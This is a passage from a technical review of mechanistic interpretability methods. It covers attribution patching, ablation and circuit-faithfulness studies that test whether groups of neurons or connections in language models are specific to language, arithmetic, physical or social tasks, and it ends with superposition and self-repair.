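scoreᵢ = (zᵢ(original) − zᵢ(alternative)) × ∂L/∂zᵢ

where zᵢ is the neuron's activation on each version of the text, and L measures how strongly the model prefers the original's correct answer to the alternative's. They illustrate it with "The keys on the table", which needs "are", and "The key on the table", which needs "is". Three neurons might have these values (the numbers are invented):

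| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records the plural, and later layers use it | 5 | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Records the plural, but nothing uses it | 5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Equally active on both | 4 | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |

A localizer would rank the first two neurons equally, while attribution patching would keep only the one that affects the verb. The third neuron might signal that a verb comes next. The model's ability to produce any verb at all may depend on that signal, but the neuron scores zero because its activation is the same on both texts.

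Estimates of this kind can be poor. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, compared them with the effects of actually replacing connections in a small model that completes documentation for Python code. The estimates accounted for only 27% of the variation in the real effects and were, on average, about twice as large as those effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of the error to nonlinear steps later in the model. Across 14 combinations of model and task, the average error for the five most influential components was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. The method seems to work better for neurons when they are measured after their nonlinear function, as Han and colleagues do. Correcting for curvature there reduced the error by only 2–7%, which Zhang and Wang think is because the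 model's response is nearly linear. However, the largest model Zhang and Wang tested has 9 billion weights, while the smallest that Han and colleagues used has 24 billion.

The method can also miss neurons that matter. *AtP* (2024), a paper on the method's failures, describes components on a flat part of a nonlinear function, where a small change has no effect but a full replacement would. The method can miss redundant neurons for a similar reason. If either arithmetic twin can supply the whole answer, slightly weakening one changes nothing, and both may score near zero.

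Nanda recommends using the method to generate hypotheses, then checking them with real interventions. Han and colleagues did this by ablating the groups they found. Errors in the scores could therefore have put the wrong neurons in a group, but they could not have caused the damage measured after ablation.

Two further choices affect which neurons enter a group. Han and colleagues calculated the scores only at the last token before the answer, so the scores miss a neuron that affects the answer only at the word "keys". They also added up each neuron's scores over all the examples of a task, so a neuron can rank highly by affecting the answer slightly in every example or strongly in a few.

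### Forty-six tasks in four domains

Of the 46 tasks, eight test language, 20 test formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and computer code), nine test physical reasoning and nine test social reasoning. Each task consists of paired questions in which a small edit changes the answer. For example, "132 − 129 =" becomes "130 − 129 =", "Ali just won the competition" becomes "Ali just lost the competition", and a torch shines on charcoal in one version and on a steel knife in the other. The four domains correspond to four networks in the human brain, but many of these tasks have not been tested in brain scans, so Han and colleagues call their assignment of tasks to domains a set of hypotheses.

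They used six open models with 24 to 123 billion weights. They included a task for a model only if the model answered both versions of the question correctly in at least 60% of the task's pairs, where guessing would give 25%. For each task, the group was the 0.1% of neurons with the highest positive scores. They compared the groups by their overlap (the Jaccard index) and by how much ablating one task's group harmed performance on every other task. To ablate a group, they replaced its neurons' activations with those from the alternative version of the question.

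Groups for two tasks in the same domain overlapped by 12.9% on average, and groups for tasks in different domains by 3.0%. Ablating a group lowered accuracy by 25.9 points on other tasks in its domain and by 2.5 points on tasks elsewhere. The breakdown by domain, averaged over the six models, shows large differences:

| Domain | Overlap within domain | Overlap with other domains | Loss within domain | Loss its groups cause elsewhere | Loss other groups cause in it |
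|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 14.2% | 3.1% | 32.0 | 3.0 | 1.9 |
| Language | 9.9% | 1.0% | 20.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Physical | 12.7% | 4.7% | 16.0 | 4.1 | 4.2 |
| Social | 8.6% | 3.0% | 7.9 | 2.0 | 3.7 |

The last two columns allow both comparisons that a crossover requires, along the rows of the damage table and down its columns. Language, formal reasoning and physical reasoning pass both. Han and colleagues tested significance by shuffling the tasks' domain labels many times and checking how often the shuffled data gave a difference as large as the real one. For social reasoning, the overlap result was significant but the two damage results were not, with p-values of 0.074 and 0.146. The social groups damage social tasks more than other groups do, but there is only weak evidence that this isn't due to chance.

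The overall loss of 25.9 points depends heavily on formal reasoning, because it weights every pair of tasks equally and 380 of the 580 pairs within domains are from formal reasoning. Weighting the four domains equally gives a loss of 19.1 points. The same difference in weighting explains why the paper has two figures for the loss within domains in Qwen2.5-32B. The table comparing models reports 24.0 points, while the table comparing group sizes reports 18.3, which matches an equal weighting of the four domains.

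Han and colleagues excluded from these figures the damage a group does to the task it was chosen for. A loss of 20.4 points for language therefore means that neurons chosen for subject–verb agreement, for example, also matter for other language tasks. This is good evidence for the positive half of the claim, because it suggests that the neurons do something more general than one test requires.

### How many neurons two groups share

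An overlap of 12.9% may sound too small to support talk of a common system, and 3.0% may sound like almost complete separation. Converting the percentages into numbers of neurons makes them easier to judge. If two groups of n neurons share s of them, the Jaccard index is J = s / (2n − s), so

s = 2nJ / (1 + J)

In Qwen2.5-32B, 0.1% of the neurons is 1,769. The average overlap in this model was 12.4% within domains and 2.6% across them. Two random groups of this size would share n²/N neurons on average, where N is the 1,769,472 neurons in the model. This gives, approximately:

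| Pair of groups | Jaccard index | Neurons shared | Share of each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same domain | 12.4% | 390 | 22% |
| Different domains | 2.6% | 90 | 5% |
| Chosen at random | 0.05% | 2 | 0.1% |

Groups from different domains share about 50 times as many neurons as expected by chance, so the domains are far from disjoint. The groups are concentrated in the same middle and late layers, which may explain a small part of the excess. But even if all the groups lay within the same quarter of the model, they would share only about seven neurons by chance.

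The table also shows that a domain has no single fixed group, since on average 78% of the neurons chosen for one task are missing from the group for another task in the same domain. "The formal reasoning neurons" could mean the neurons common to all 20 tasks, those that appear in any of them, or those with the highest average score. These sets would differ, and so would the damage from ablating them. It is also unclear whether the 390 shared neurons cause the damage to the second task. Ablating them separately from the other 1,379 would show how much they contribute.

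Han and colleagues also used an algorithm to cluster the tasks by how much their groups of neurons overlapped. The clusters agreed well with the four domains, scoring 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. This supports the boundaries they drew between domains, but not the number of domains, because they set the algorithm to produce four clusters.

### Reasoning, topic or format

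Tasks within a domain share vocabulary as well as a kind of reasoning. Social tasks mention people and feelings, and physical tasks mention objects and materials. Neurons that respond to these topics might produce the same pattern of overlap without doing any of the reasoning.

Han and colleagues tested this with the smallest version of GPT-2, which can represent such topics but cannot solve most of the tasks. It answered both versions correctly for 77% of the language pairs, but for only 3% of the formal, 5% of the physical and 9% of the social pairs. These scores are below chance because GPT-2 usually chose the same answer for both versions. Overlap within domains was 2.7 times the overlap across them, compared with 3.5 to 5.9 times in the large models. Without the language tasks, the ratio fell to 1.6. The separation between kinds of reasoning therefore seems to appear only in models that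 can solve the tasks.

GPT-2 is a weak control, however, because it differs from the other models in more than ability. It has only 36,864 neurons, so each group contains about 37, and the overlap between such small groups is noisy. The scores may also mean little in a model that barely reacts to the difference between the two versions.

The other control clustered the tasks by how similar their wording was, using four measures. The clusters based on sentence meaning agreed with the four domains at 0.39, and those based on the other three measures at 0.04 to 0.36, all well below the 0.78 for neurons. Han and colleagues then tested whether being in the same domain still predicted overlap after accounting for similar wording. It did with all four measures, but the effect was much smaller with the measure of sentence meaning (0.14) than with the other three (0.38 to 0.47). Similar content may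 therefore explain a good part of the overlap, though not all of it.

Neither control fully accounts for the format of the questions. Seven of the nine physical tasks and three of the nine social ones give two labelled examples and ask the model to label a third. Most arithmetic tasks end in a number. Han and colleagues scored neurons just before the answer, so tasks with the same kind of answer might share neurons that help produce it, regardless of the reasoning before it. Presenting every domain in every format would separate the effects of domain and format.

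### Larger groups and less misleading replacements

Han and colleagues repeated the analysis with groups of different sizes. The overlaps below are averages over six models, while the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B alone, with the four domains weighted equally:

| Share of neurons | Overlap within / across domains | Loss within domain | Loss elsewhere | Ratio of losses | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
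| 0.05% | 12.8% / 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 | 12.9 | 13.8 |
| 0.1% | 12.9% / 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| 1% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 | 4.7 | 22.8 |
| 5% | 14.1% / 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 | 2.6 | 26.4 |

As the groups grow, the ratio of the loss inside the domain to the loss outside it falls, but the difference between them rises. The neurons with the highest scores are the most selective. Ablating neurons further down the ranking still does more harm inside the domain than outside, but the harm outside is also substantial. At 5%, ablating a group lowers performance on tasks in other domains by 16.6 points, so the group can't be said to have no other role.

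Larger groups overlap more by chance, which explains some of the change. If two random groups each contain a share p of the neurons, their expected Jaccard index is about p / (2 − p), or 2.6% when p is 5%. The observed overlap across domains was 10.2%, so chance doesn't explain most of it.

Han and colleagues also tested the 5% groups by asking Qwen2.5-32B how a rubber band left in a hot car differs from one kept at room temperature. The model got the physics right but made grammatical errors when they zeroed the language neurons, and it wrote grammatically but got the physics wrong when they zeroed the physical reasoning neurons. These results look like a double dissociation in ordinary writing, but they come from one question, and each ablation removed about 88,000 neurons.

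The choice of replacement values matters even more than group size. Han and colleagues compared three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, using the 0.1% groups. Each cell gives the loss on other tasks in the same domain, followed by the loss on tasks elsewhere:

| Domain | Contrasting input | Average | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
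| Physical | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

Losses are larger within domains than elsewhere under every method, but the losses within domains are much smaller with averages or zeros than with values from a contrasting input. Those values push the model towards the wrong answer, so the smaller losses better indicate how much the model depends on these neurons. Replacing the physical reasoning neurons with their averages lowers scores on other physical tasks by only 1.8 points, so the model can evidently do most of this reasoning without the information they carry.

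### What a contrasting input cannot reveal

Activations copied from a contrasting input can also hide a role, because they keep whatever the two inputs have in common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give the example of replacing "Angela Merkel is the leader of" with "Joe Biden is the leader of". This can reveal components that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not components that recognise a political leader or prepare to name a country, because those do the same thing in both cases.

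Suppose an experimenter ablates language neurons while the model computes "132 − 129 =", replacing their activations with those from "130 − 129 =". The two questions have the same grammar, so a neuron that handles only grammar will have nearly the same activation on both. Replacing its activation would therefore barely change the arithmetic score, even if the model could not process the question without that neuron. The neuron would also get a score near zero for arithmetic, so it would not count towards the overlap between the two groups. Both of the study's main measures could therefore miss the neuron's role in answering arithmetic questions.

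Ablating neurons with averages or zeros partly answers this objection. Zeroing a neuron removes its contribution even if that contribution is the same for both versions of a question. Replacing it with an average may do so too, unless the average is close to the neuron's usual value on such questions. With either method, ablating a group lowered scores on tasks in other domains by only 0.6 or 0.7 points on average. If the language neurons had been essential for reading arithmetic questions, zeroing them should have done much more damage. This is the study's best evidence that the groups have no large second role in the other domains, though it comes from one model.

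The scoring also misses some kinds of damage, whichever replacement values are used. A model passes if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the alternative answer in each version of the question. Nanda notes that comparing two candidates cancels out anything that favours both equally. For example, if ablating a group made the model much less likely to answer a sum with a number, but the probabilities of "3" and "1" fell by the same proportion, the score would not change. Letting the model write its own answers, as in the rubber-band example but on many questions, would expose this kind of damage.

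A different replacement also can't recover neurons that the selection missed. Neurons that every task needs would be in none of the 46 groups if they behave the same way on both versions of each question. The support group in the first section's damage table could consist of such neurons. Low overlap between the groups therefore shows that different neurons distinguish right answers from wrong ones in different domains, but the rest of the processing may still be shared.

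### Blocks, neurons and features

Han and colleagues traced only neurons. Li and Subramani compared neurons with whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks to see how the result depends on the size of the unit. Their six tasks were addition, true-or-false logic, naming the person who receives something, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and two sets of school science questions, one easy and one hard. They used five models with 2.6 to 4 billion weights.

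They traced each of 1,000 examples separately and kept the 10% of units with the highest scores. A task's circuit then consisted of the units that appeared in at least half of the examples. If S is the task's circuit and Cᵢ is the set of units kept for example i, the reuse is

reuse = average over examples of |S ∩ Cᵢ| / |Cᵢ|

which is high if the same units matter from one example to the next. To measure specificity, let Δ(A, B) be the loss on task A after ablating the circuit for task B. Then

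specificity gap for A = Δ(A, A) − average of Δ(A, B) over the other tasks B

They used two tracing methods. One, integrated gradients, averages the gradient at five points between the two inputs. The other, relevance patching, uses a single backward pass but treats the nonlinear steps as if they were linear. Arora and colleagues found that it identified smaller and more accurate circuits for subject–verb agreement than a similar averaging method. The results for Li and Subramani's two kinds of unit were almost opposite:

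| Unit | Tracing method | Median reuse | Mean specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and blocks | Integrated gradients | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | Integrated gradients | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The same heads and blocks recur across examples, but removing another task's circuit harms a task about as much as removing its own. Neurons are specific to their task, but few of them recur. These results come from setting the units to zero. Replacing neurons with their averages instead gave slightly larger gaps between the harm from removing a task's own circuit and the harm from removing another's, at 36.1 and 30.7 points.

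Simple counting explains much of the result for large units. The model Gemma 2 2B has 26 feed-forward blocks and 208 attention heads, so the top 10% of these components is about 23. The circuits chosen by integrated gradients consisted almost entirely of feed-forward blocks. If two tasks each select 22 of the 26 blocks, they must share at least 18, which gives a Jaccard index of at least 0.69 even if the tasks have nothing in common. Zeroing 22 of the 26 blocks would also ruin the model, whichever task they were selected for.

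A block in this model contains 9,216 neurons. If some of them serve addition and others serve science questions, the block will matter to both tasks, even if each neuron is specialised. Finding that a large unit matters to several tasks is therefore no evidence that the smaller units inside it do too.

Some large units seem to have a general role. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components: 14 feed-forward blocks and three attention heads. One of the heads directed 76% of its attention to the marker that opens every text, regardless of the task. Addition was a partial exception. Li and Subramani ablated only the components that appeared in its circuit but not in another task's, which removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on other tasks.

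The low reuse of neurons may partly reflect the size of the groups. In Gemma 2 2B, 10% of the neurons is about 24,000, and many of these must have small scores, so minor differences between examples could move them in or out of the list. But neurons recurred much less than heads and blocks at every size Li and Subramani tried, from 1% to 30%. Specificity fell as they kept more neurons. At 30%, the gaps were 18.1 and 14.8 points, in line with the larger groups of Han and colleagues.

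Removing the few neurons that do recur lowered accuracy far more than removing a random set of the same size. Averaged over the tasks, the difference was about half of the models' original accuracy. Two tasks were exceptions. Removing the neurons for true-or-false logic did little more harm than removing random ones, and removing those for naming the person who receives something left accuracy unchanged.

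Another experiment on Gemma 2 2B may explain why the naming neurons mattered so little. Li and Subramani used sparse features instead of neurons. A separate network learns these features by rewriting the residual stream as a combination of a few items from a long list. Ablating the 256 features that recurred across the naming examples left accuracy at 100%, but ablating the top 10% of features for each example separately divided the right name's probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the recurring features represent the sentence template, while the features that pick out the name differ between examples. That would fit the neuron result too. But the top 10% for one example is about 1,000 to 3,000 features, far more than 256, and removing that many might do great damage whatever they represent.

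Sparse features, which researchers often hope will be cleaner units than neurons, behaved much like neurons in this model. Their specificity gap was 28.3% of the original accuracy, compared with 29.7% for neurons, and their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4%. Most of the improvement in reuse came from addition. The clearest advantage of features was that their circuits had about a tenth as many units.

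### Specific without being fixed

Both studies find that groups of neurons can be specific, but they describe similar amounts of overlap in opposite terms. For all but one pair of tasks, Li and Subramani found a Jaccard index of at most 0.19 between the groups of neurons, which they call barely overlapping. The exception was the two sets of science questions, which had an index of 0.35 to 0.56 and are the closest their study comes to two tasks from one domain. Han and colleagues regard an average index of 0.129 between tasks in the same domain as substantial. Both descriptions are defensible, since 0.129 is far above chance but leaves most of each group unshared.

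Han and colleagues added up scores over a whole task, which gave a single list of neurons but didn't show how many of them matter in any one example. Li and Subramani's results suggest that the list could combine a small core that recurs across examples with many neurons that matter only sometimes. Suppose each sum depends on a different selection of 50 neurons from a pool of 1,000. Ablating the whole pool would destroy addition and might harm nothing else, in which case the pool would be specific to addition. But two sums would share only two or three neurons on average, so tracing one sum would reveal little about how the model does the next. We don't know whether the large models work this way, because Li and Subramani measured reuse only in models with up to 4 billion weights.

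The disagreement between tracing methods is harder to reconcile with the idea that each task has a single group of neurons. For the same task and model, integrated gradients and relevance patching chose sets of neurons with an average Jaccard index of only 0.16. For heads and blocks the figure was 0.23, lower than the 0.56 between circuits that integrated gradients found for two different tasks. Yet both methods found neurons whose removal harmed the target task much more than removing another task's neurons did. Removing the neurons that both methods chose may cause most of this damage, or a model may contain several largely different groups that are each specific to the same task. Ablating the shared neurons and each method's remaining neurons separately would help decide between these explanations.

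## Whether a group can do the task by itself

The support group in the first section's damage table is much like a computer's power supply, which every program needs. Testing the model on other tasks exposes such a group, but an experimenter could still find a group that serves only one task and mistake it for the whole mechanism. Ablating a tenth of the neurons that do addition might ruin addition, and the experimenter would learn nothing about the other nine tenths.

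To check whether a group includes everything a task requires, experimenters keep the group and replace the rest of the model. If the model can still do the task, the group is sufficient for it.

### Scoring what a circuit preserves

Studies of sufficiency mostly use circuits made of connections rather than neurons. Each attention head and feed-forward block takes as input the sum of the earlier ones' outputs, and each term in that sum counts as a connection. An experimenter can therefore change what one block receives from another without changing its other inputs. Hanna and colleagues run a model on "The keys on the cabinet" but give every connection outside the circuit its value from "The key on the cabinet". The model will then predict "is" unless the circuit carries the information that the subject is plural from the input to the output.

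The usual measure of success is normalised faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

Here m is how strongly the intact model prefers "are" to "is" on the original text, m_∅ is the same preference on the contrasting text, and m_C is the preference when only the circuit keeps its original values. If m = 4, m_∅ = −4 and m_C = 2.8, then

F = (2.8 + 4) / (4 + 4) = 0.85

A score of 1 means the circuit fully restores the preference, and 0 means it restores none of it. When the two texts are mirror images, as here, a model with no preference (m_C = 0) scores 0.5, so a lower score means the model still favours the wrong answer. Scores can exceed 1 if the circuit leaves out connections that work against the right answer.

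A perfect score means that the circuit is enough to tell the plural sentence from the singular one while the rest of the model is still running. It doesn't mean that the circuit could work alone, because the replaced connections, as with ablation, still carry whatever the two texts have in common.

The fact that a group of neurons can do a task by itself is not evidence that it is specific to that task, since the whole model is sufficient for every task it can do. To test specificity, one can keep only the circuit for task A while running the model on task B, using original and contrasting texts from task B. The resulting score is called cross-task faithfulness.

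### Ten tasks in five models

Hanna and colleagues used overlap and cross-task faithfulness to look for a language network in five models with 2 to 8 billion weights. Five of their tasks test language itself: subject–verb agreement, pronoun gender, words such as "ever" that need a negative context, naming a word's category, and forming plurals of invented words. The other five, which they call functional, test abilities that people exercise through language: naming the person who receives something, tracking which box holds an object, recalling an object's colour, choosing an end year later than a start year, and naming a country's capital.

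For each task they estimated the effect of every connection from 500 examples, ranked the connections by the size of the effect, and kept the smallest set with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. On average, this took between 0.71% of the connections, for subject–verb agreement, and 3.00%, for colours. The medians over pairs of tasks were:

| Pair of tasks | Overlap | Cross-task faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
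| Two language tasks | 0.15 | 0.11 |
| Two functional tasks | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| One of each | 0.11 | 0.01 in one direction, 0.05 in the other |

The overlaps are well above chance, since two random circuits with 2% of the connections each would have an overlap of about 0.01. But the circuits for language tasks overlapped barely more with one another than with those for functional tasks, so no single language network appeared. The method can detect similar circuits, since those for naming a country's capital and naming a capital's country had an overlap of 0.43, and those for the three tasks about people, boxes and colours averaged 0.27.

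Hanna and colleagues added two tasks to check whether functional circuits overlap with language circuits only because the questions are in English. The tasks were bare sums, which they tested in one model, and repeating random tokens. The overlap of these two with the language tasks still averaged 0.09. The circuits overlap partly because they all include the same feed-forward blocks, but leaving these blocks out lowered the median overlap only from 0.11 to 0.10.

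Measured by cross-task faithfulness, however, circuits for language tasks did better on other language tasks than on functional tasks. When Hanna and colleagues clustered the tasks by which circuits could do them, the language tasks formed their own group. But a circuit from one language task typically restored only about a tenth of the preference on another. In the example above, that would move the model from −4 to about −3.1, and it would still choose "is".

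### Few shared connections, but important ones

The two results are compatible because overlap counts every connection equally. Suppose two circuits have 1,000 connections each and share 200 of them, which gives an overlap of 200 / 1,800 = 0.11. Each circuit may do much of the other's task if those 200 carry most of the relevant information, but neither will be useful for the other's task if the 200 matter little to both. So language tasks could share about as many connections with functional tasks as with one another, while the connections they share with one another matter more.

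Size also limits overlap. Even if the agreement circuit were entirely inside the colour circuit, their overlap would be at most 0.71 / 3.00 = 0.24. Cross-task faithfulness has the opposite bias, because a large circuit is more likely to include the parts required for another task. The colour and category circuits, both large, performed best on other tasks.

Low overlap may not mean that two mechanisms differ. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) defines strong circuit non-uniqueness as when two circuits with little in common are both faithful on the same task. If a model contains such circuits, a tracing method might pick one for verbs and another for pronouns, even though either would work for both.

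Low cross-task faithfulness is also weaker evidence of separation than it looks. A circuit works only if it forms an unbroken path from input to output. Two tasks might share nine of ten processing steps, and each circuit would still fail at the other's task because it lacks the tenth. Ablating either circuit would then harm both tasks. Showing that a circuit has no other role therefore requires removing it as well as running it alone.

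### Connections against neurons

In their 46-task study, Han and colleagues found a much sharper division between domains than Hanna and colleagues did, mostly because language tasks overlapped less with other tasks (0.01 instead of 0.11). The average overlap among language tasks was no higher, at 0.10 compared with 0.15 in Hanna and colleagues' study. A good explanation has to account for the lower overlap between domains.

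The choice of tasks is an unlikely explanation. Five of the eight language tasks in the larger study test agreement, and three of those concern a determiner and its noun. This similarity should raise the overlap among language tasks, but it would not lower their overlap with arithmetic. The bare sums that Hanna and colleagues tried overlapped with language tasks nearly as much as the functional tasks did, even though tracking people and boxes may be closer to language than arithmetic is.

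Model size is harder to rule out, since the larger study used models with 24 to 123 billion weights. Within that range, the ratio of overlap within domains to overlap across them showed no clear trend with size. It was 3.5 in the smallest model, 5.9 in one with 32 billion weights, and 4.3 in the largest. The ratio could still change between 8 and 24 billion weights.

The choice of unit probably matters, because two tasks can share a block, or a connection between feed-forward blocks, while using different neurons. Hanna and colleagues repeated their analysis with finer units, the individual numbers in the outputs of heads and blocks, which they call neurons. Overlap was low between nearly all tasks, and they still found no language network. But cross-task faithfulness separated language from functional tasks more clearly than it had with connections. Finer units alone evidently do not reproduce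 the pattern that Han and colleagues found, though neurons inside the feed-forward blocks might.

The selection rule seems the strongest explanation. When Han and colleagues widened their groups from 0.1% of neurons to 5%, the overlaps became 0.14 within domains and 0.10 across them, close to the figures for connections. They also selected only helpful neurons at the last token, which may matter too. Hanna and colleagues included connections that work against the right answer, and their circuits had to reach back to the input, where many tasks may need the same early processing. Applying both rules to the same tasks in one model would show how much each choice contributes.

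### Language against arithmetic

Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, kept the method of Hanna and colleagues but controlled the tasks more tightly. They gave five models the same sums in digits and in words, and also asked the models to spell out a sum without calculating it. These are some of the faithfulness scores for Qwen3-8B, with circuits that contain the top 2.5% of connections:

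| Circuit found for | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Verb agreement | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 0.60 | 0.53 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| Sums in words | 0.61 | 0.57 | −0.01 | 0.03 |
| Spelling out a sum | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| Verb agreement | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.13 | 0.48 |
| Pronoun gender | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 1.01 |

The two arithmetic circuits are nearly interchangeable, so they do not depend on whether the numbers appear as digits or words. Neither circuit works for agreement or pronouns. This is good evidence that tasks do not share a circuit merely because they share a format.

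The arithmetic circuits are not very good at arithmetic either. The circuit for sums in digits scores 0.60 on its own task, which means the model only slightly favours the right answer if the contrast is roughly symmetrical. The circuit for spelling out a sum reaches 0.48 even though it was not chosen for any calculation. Kisako and colleagues suggest that keeping a fixed 2.5% of connections gives the spelling circuits more than spelling needs. When they instead kept the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85, the spelling circuits did worse on other tasks, and the division between language and arithmetic remained.

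The agreement circuit's score of 0.24 on sums may be an artefact rather than partial transfer. Mixing activations from two texts can lower a model's confidence in either answer, which by itself moves the score from 0 towards 0.5. Something similar may have happened on another task, in which the model must give the first term to calculate in an expression such as 6 + 2 * 5. Both arithmetic circuits and all three language circuits scored between 0.30 and 0.36 on it. This may be partly because the test scored only the first token of the answer. When Kisako and colleagues scored the whole term, the three language circuits generally did worse.

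Kisako and colleagues included a task on arithmetic expressions to give language and arithmetic the best chance of sharing a circuit. In the matching language task, the model must give the head word of the lowest constituent in a short sentence, so both tasks require working out which items belong together. In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for expressions scored 0.14 on sentences, and the circuit for sentences scored 0.18 on expressions. The researchers speculate that the models, unlike people, do not parse sums before solving them.

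One result in Gemma-2-2B fits the division less well. The circuit for turning a spelled-out sum into digits scored 1.14 on the sentence task, compared with 1.26 for that task's own circuit. This may be because both tasks ask the model to pick an item out of the prompt.

### How far to trust the scores

In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) remeasured the faithfulness of a published circuit for naming the person who receives something. The score changed when they ablated connections instead of whole components. It was lower when they used activations from other texts instead of averages, although for connections this difference was not statistically significant. It also rose as they averaged over more texts. Some combinations of these choices gave scores above 100% or below 0%. They point out that the original researchers might have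 found a different circuit, and inferred a different algorithm, if they had ablated the model differently.

In the same year, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, proposed replacing a single score with three statistical tests:

- **Equivalence** tests sufficiency. The circuit and the full model should be equally likely to outperform each other on a random example. A circuit that falls slightly short on 190 of 200 examples fails, even if its average faithfulness is 0.98.
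- **Independence** tests necessity. After the experimenter removes the circuit, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's. If a backup outside the circuit can do the task, a relationship should remain.
- **Minimality** tests for unnecessary connections. The experimenter adds superfluous connections to the circuit and uses them as a standard for judging whether removing one of the original connections makes a real difference.

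The independence test shuffles the pairing of the two sets of scores to see how strong a relationship chance would produce. With few examples, the test may miss a real relationship, which makes it easier to pass. None of the three tests involves a second task, so a circuit could pass them all and still have other roles.

Later work uses parts of this approach. *MechRL* (2026) checks that removing a circuit destroys the behaviour and that a random circuit of the same size is unfaithful. It calls the second check specificity, but this check tests which connections matter, not which tasks they serve. The 85% threshold is still in use, for example in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), which traces how models distinguish living things from objects.

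That study and the one by Kisako and colleagues calculate faithfulness for each example and then average the scores, which can distort the result. Suppose the gap between the original and contrasting texts is 8 in one example, and the circuit recovers 7 of it. In another example, the gap is 0.1 and the circuit moves the preference by 0.3 in the wrong direction. The two scores are 0.875 and −3, with an average of −1.06. Dividing the total effect by the total gap instead gives 6.7 / 8.1 = 0.83. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues for using the totals, on the grounds that very low scores on examples with tiny gaps result from the formula and not from major defects in the circuit.

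*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) compared circuits of equal size from the same discovery method and found pairs in which the more faithful circuit did worse on new examples. In one set of such pairs, the more faithful circuit performed worse by an average of 11.75 percentage points. Using a different formula for faithfulness would not remove this problem.

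## Searching for a second role

Cross-task tests, whether they remove a group or run a circuit alone, can find a second role only in the tasks researchers think to test. Removing a group chosen for its role in grammar might leave arithmetic and French unaffected, but the group could still matter for reading chess notation. Finding such a role requires a search that doesn't start from a list of tasks.

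### Several features in the same neurons

A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. One explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features (properties of a text, such as being in French) than it has neurons, by assigning them overlapping combinations of neurons. Two neurons, for example, can represent three features:

| Feature present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
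|---|---|---|
| English plural subject | 1 | 0 |
| French | 0 | 1 |
| Chess notation | 1 | 1 |

Later layers can recover each feature with a simple sum, counting negative results as zero:

plural = n₁ − n₂

French = n₂ − n₁

chess = n₁ + n₂ − 1

Each sum is 1 when its own feature is present and 0 when either of the other two is. The scheme fails in the rare case that an English plural subject and French occur together, because the activations are then the same as for chess.

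Setting neuron 1 to zero destroys the plural signal and leaves French intact. It also changes the activations for chess notation to 0 and 1, so later layers process it as French. An experimenter who tested only English grammar and French would miss this effect and conclude that neuron 1 is used only for grammar.

*Toy Models of Superposition*, a 2022 study of small networks, describes one network that had both neurons with a single meaning and neurons with several, called polysemantic neurons. It also notes that neurons in the first feed-forward layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic. Barez and colleagues caution that polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) cite work reporting that a network with enough neurons for all its features can also develop polysemantic ones, depending on its initial weights.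 The cause of polysemanticity matters little to the claim that a group has no other role.

### When other units make up for the loss

A second role can also stay hidden because other units compensate when the group is gone. To measure this, researchers ablate a component and record the change in the logit of the right token, which is the token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities. They compare it with the change in the component's direct effect, which is what its own output adds to that logit:

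repair = change in the logit − change in the direct effect

If a component adds 0.5 to the logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) measured this in *The Hydra Effect*, using a model with 7 billion weights and 1,209 factual prompts. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. Often a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the logit of the model's top prediction, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

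Whole layers are large units, so Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads instead, using up to a million tokens of ordinary text. Repair was common but partial, and it varied greatly from token to token, sometimes exceeding the effect that was lost. Before predicting a token, the model divides the stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so whatever remains counts for more. This rescaling, which involves no backup, made up for roughly 30% of a head's direct effect. A few neurons in the last feed-forward block also contributed, mostly because they had counteracted the head's output and did so less once it was removed. These neurons varied with the text. For one head, no neuron was among the top ten contributors on more than 16% of the tokens with the most repair.

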